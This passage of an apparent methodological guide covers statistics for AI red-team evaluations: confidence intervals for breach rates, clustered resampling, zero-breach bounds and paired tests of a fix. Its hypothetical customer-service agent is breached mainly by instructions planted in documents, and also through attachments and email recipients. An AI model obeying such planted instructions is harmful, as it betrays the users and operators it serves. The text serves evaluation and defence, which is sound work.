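Even a tiny correlation within groups matters if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined comparisons between models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the models ranked third and fourth, the correlation within a subject was only about 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19, which raised the number of questions needed to tell the two models apart from about 34,000 to about 41,000.

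The team has to decide which attempts to group together. If several goals share a scenario, or one attack template appears under many goals, it may be better to group attempts by scenario or template. When an attacker uses what it learned from one goal on later goals, the attempts in its campaign are not independent. Five such campaigns therefore provide five independent observations of what a campaign achieves, however many attempts each one contains.

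### An interval for the 14.6%

The textbook interval for a rate p from n attempts is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When there are no breaches, p is zero and the interval has no width, as if the target were certainly safe. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 breaches in 82 verdicts, it gives 9% to 24%. That is too narrow, because the formula still treats the verdicts as independent.

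The team can account for the correlation by using the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole goals. A computer draws a goal at random, records all of its verdicts, and puts it back before the next draw. After 20 draws, goal 1 may have turned up twice and goal 3 not at all. The computer calculates the average breach rate for the 20 draws and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval, here about 5% to 25%.

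*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that resampling individual verdicts instead of cards would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow again. One part of that study had saved only the overall rates for sets of 670 answers to 52 prompts, so it couldn't resample the prompts. It used a Wilson interval with n = 52 instead of 670, which is the cautious choice.

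| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---:|
| Wilson, 82 independent verdicts | 9% to 24% |
| Resampling 20 whole goals | 5% to 25% |
| Wilson, effective sample size of 37 | 7% to 29% |
| Wilson, one observation per goal (n = 20) | 5% to 35% |

Only the first row ignores the correlation. The last is the most cautious because it assumes the repeats add no information. The third is a reasonable choice for this test, although 20 goals give only a rough estimate of r.

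Resampling is less trustworthy with so few goals. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals as the number of items grows large, but 20 isn't large. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, keeping each item's 84 answers together. For one effect on harmful answers, a standard test gave a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) of 0.025, but the bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect pointed the same way in 99.5% of the resamples, but in a few of them harmful answers hardly varied, which made the error estimates unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result.

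A simple binomial interval such as Wilson's is enough when each independent unit gives one yes-or-no result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) uses such an interval for a model that gives a single fixed response to each prompt. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the interval is about 42% to 58%, which is too wide to tell many systems apart.

The interval also applies to the share of goals breached at least once, because each goal counts once. Six breached goals out of 20 give an interval of 15% to 52%. The interval applies to frozen replays of one attack too, if the question is how often that attack works and the target starts afresh each time. The earlier replays of the document attack succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts, which gives an interval of 46% to 72%. Rehberger's main attack on auto mode succeeded in three of five attempts, which gives 23% to 88%.

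### Where the guidance disagrees

Guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation has grown quickly, but much of it is for benchmarks, and red teams have to adapt it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the agency's draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published further advice in July, but its *Best Practice* (2026) explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

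*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The first has a narrower interval because it excludes the chance variation from choosing the questions. Red teams can use this distinction directly. In the hypothetical test, the average rate of 14% has an interval of about 7% to 21% for these 20 goals, compared with 5% to 25% for goals of this kind in general. The 7% to 21% interval is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the 14 goals without breaches as impossible to breach.

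NIST's *New Report* recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. In tests with 22 AI models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

Sources disagree about using bootstrap intervals for small tests. The garak scanner calculates them by default once it has at least 30 results, and its *Reporting* page warns against lowering that minimum. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow even with well over 30 results. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent results, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap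 interval also fell below 95%. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which start from a prior assumption about the rate and update it with the results.

By default, garak sends each prompt five times, so six prompts are enough to reach its minimum of 30 outputs, which makes the minimum too easy to meet. If the bootstrap resamples those outputs individually, its interval will be too narrow whenever answers to the same prompt tend to agree.

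*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended reporting the number of questions and a standard error with every score. It also proposed a correction for clusters of related questions, but when Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered datasets, intervals with that correction were still unreliable. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size. The model's assumptions matched how they generated the data, so it may perform worse on real tests.

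Reports also differ in how they handle judge errors. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* calls for at least a standard error but warns that this reflects only sampling noise. For comparisons between systems that use a model as judge, it suggests starting with 50 to 100 trusted labels to calibrate the judge. garak, which calls its judges detectors, widens its intervals to allow for their errors when their error rates are available. Otherwise, it treats them as perfect. These error rates come from responses labeled partly by people and partly by language models, according to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*. Any mistakes in the labels therefore affect the correction.

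### When no attempt succeeds

A test with no breaches can still give an upper limit on the breach rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no breach in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for large n, but the exact formula is better for small n. For example, the exact bound after five defended attempts at one goal is 45%. We therefore can't infer much about any single goal from 11 to 20, even though every attempt at those goals was defended.

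Trajectory Labs found no breach in 720 attempts on Claude Code's auto mode, spread over 72 scenarios. The bound depends on how much the ten attempts at each scenario agree:

| Correlation within a scenario | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| r = 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| r = 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| r = 1 (always agree) | 72 | 4% |

The team can't tell from the test which row is right, because r can't be estimated when every attempt has the same outcome. They should report the first and last rows, or use a value of r estimated from another target that the same attacks did breach. Even the 4% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

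The bound also assumes that the judge catches every breach. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises from 0.4% to 0.5%.

A low upper bound isn't necessarily evidence of improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test with 520 prompts and two possible harm rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. A target with the higher rate would pass without a failure 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that the developer has halved the risk. By contrast, 299 prompts are enough to give a target with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure.

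A strong attacker's failure can be much stronger evidence of safety than a clean benchmark. In another of Kaur's examples, an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test meant to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe targets, its failure is weak evidence of safety. These rates are illustrative, and a red team rarely knows the real ones, because measuring them requires testing the attacker on targets already known to be safe or unsafe.

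### Testing a fix twice

Instructions in documents caused eight of the 12 breaches. Suppose the developer changes the customer-service agent to ignore them. For each of the 20 goals, the red team picks one saved attack, choosing one that worked if it has one, and replays it ten times on each version. The old version needs new replays too, because the team chose some attacks for their past success.

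| Goal | Cause of the original breach | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Follows documents | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | Follows documents | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | Any recipient | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | Follows documents | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | Follows documents | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 6 | Unscanned attachments | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 7 to 20, together | None | 0 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
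| Total | | 27 of 200 | 5 of 200 |

The success rate fell from 13.5% to 2.5%. Because each attack ran on both versions, the team can subtract the two rates for each goal and resample the 20 differences. This paired comparison gives a drop of 11 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 21. Comparing each goal with itself removes the effect of some goals being harder than others. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares defenses against prompt injection similarly, resampling 90 cases with the same random draws for every defense.

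Successful document attacks fell from 24 in 40 to 2 in 40, while the other two stayed at 3 in 20. The fix therefore worked against the weakness it targeted, though not perfectly, with no sign that it affected the others.

With only one replay per version, the team could use the exact McNemar test, which *ASPI* (2026) applies to prompt injections delivered by two different routes. The test uses only goals whose outcome differs between the two versions. If the fix did nothing, each of these goals would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of six goals all changing in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5^6, or 3%. With five goals it would be 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so a test with only six vulnerable goals could miss a fix that changes five of them from breached to defended.

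The team then starts a fresh search on each version, giving an adaptive attacker with an empty memory up to 50 attempts per goal. The attacker breaches 11 goals on the old version and 9 on the new one. It breaches eight of these on both versions, three only on the old one and one only on the new one. If the fix had no effect, a split of three to one or worse would occur 63% of the time, so this is no real evidence that the fix stops a determined attacker. It isn't good evidence that the fix fails either, because the estimated drop of 10 points has an interval running from a rise of about 10 points to a drop of about 30.

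The two tests can disagree because the replays cover only known attacks, whereas an attacker in a fresh search can use the email tool or find another way to make the agent read a planted instruction. The team should also compare how many attempts each breach took. If the attacker needed about five attempts per goal before the fix and 30 afterwards, the fix has made attacks harder even though the number of breached goals has barely changed.

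Conversely, replays can show no change while new attacks succeed less often. Suppose the developer removes detailed error messages that helped the attacker improve its attempts. Every saved attack still works, but an attacker starting from nothing breaches fewer goals. Someone who already has a working attack doesn't need the error messages, so the developer still has to fix the weakness itself.

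### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A confidence interval doesn't guarantee either condition. A larger sample would have narrowed the intervals in the comparison of 392 tries with a single try, but the comparison would still have been wrong.

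In practice, six things have to match:

| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Goals | One list includes harmless requests that any target would answer |
| Attack budget | One attacker gets 50 tries per goal and the other gets one |
| Judge | A keyword check scores one target and a human reader scores the other |
| Attacker | One target faces fixed attacks and the other a person who knows its defenses |
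| Target version and settings | A filter is active in one test and switched off in the other |
| Attempts without a verdict | One team excludes them and the other counts them as defended |

If the comparison is about one of these items, only that item should differ. A test of a new filter, for example, changes only the target.

Comparing adaptive attackers requires the same attacker model, the same starting knowledge and the same number of attempts. The messages can differ because an adaptive attacker writes different ones for each target. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, but recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judges. It also asks testers who refine a protocol over several rounds to record each change, the reason for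 it and its effect on the results. This practice would also suit an attacker that changes between runs.

Teams that saved every attempt can correct some mismatches between reports afterwards. They can send both sets of responses to one judge, recalculate both rates under the same rule for missing verdicts, or count only the first ten attempts of a 50-attempt search. However, they can't tell from the saved attempts whether an attack they never ran would have succeeded.

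Software can also change the list of goals without the tester noticing. garak reports ASR@k as "hit@k" and leaves out any prompt with fewer than k usable outputs. In the hypothetical test, this method would give 23% for k = 2 and 37% for k = 3. About 6 points of that increase come from dropping goals 7 to 10, which have only two verdicts each, and the rest comes from the third attempt. The output includes the number of eligible prompts, so a careful reader can spot the change.

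Once the conditions match, the team should calculate an interval for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Suppose 40 of 100 independent attempts succeed against one target and 25 of 100 against another. The intervals for the two success rates, 31% to 50% and 18% to 34%, overlap. The interval for the difference is about 2 to 28 percentage points, which excludes zero.

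### A one-page report

The following report uses the original counts from the hypothetical test, before the three responses with judge errors go back to the judge. It assumes the logs show that slow servers caused all eight timeouts.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Customer-service agent with its filters and tools, same version throughout |
| Attacker | Same model throughout, starting each run afresh |
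| Attacker changes between runs | None |
| Planned attempts | 100 (20 goals, once in each of 5 runs) |
| Verdicts | 82, but only 8 of 20 for goals 7 to 10 |
| Breaches | 12, all confirmed by a human reader |
| Breached goals | 6 of 20 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 3, grouped by root cause |
| Errors by source | Target's API 6, judge 3, attacker refusal 1 |
| Timeouts by kind | Slow infrastructure 8, attacker's budget 0, target hung 0 |
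| Breaches per attempt with a verdict | 14.6% (95% interval 7% to 29%) |
| Breaches per planned attempt | 12% to 30%, depending on the missing verdicts |
| ASR@2 | 23% (95% interval about 8% to 40%) |
| Goals breached within five planned attempts | 30% (95% interval 15% to 52%), or up to 50% depending on the missing verdicts |
| Replays of the document attack | 30 of 50 (95% interval 46% to 72%) |
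| Replays of the recipient attack | 11 of 50 (95% interval 13% to 35%) |
| Replays of the attachment attack | 2 of 50 (95% interval 1% to 13%) |

The two kinds of range in this report shouldn't be merged. The 7% to 29% range shows how much the rate could vary by chance with other goals and attempts of the same kind, if the missing verdicts are typical. The 12% to 30% range shows how much the missing verdicts could have changed this test's result. Testing more goals would narrow the first range, but the second would narrow only if a larger share of attempts were completed.
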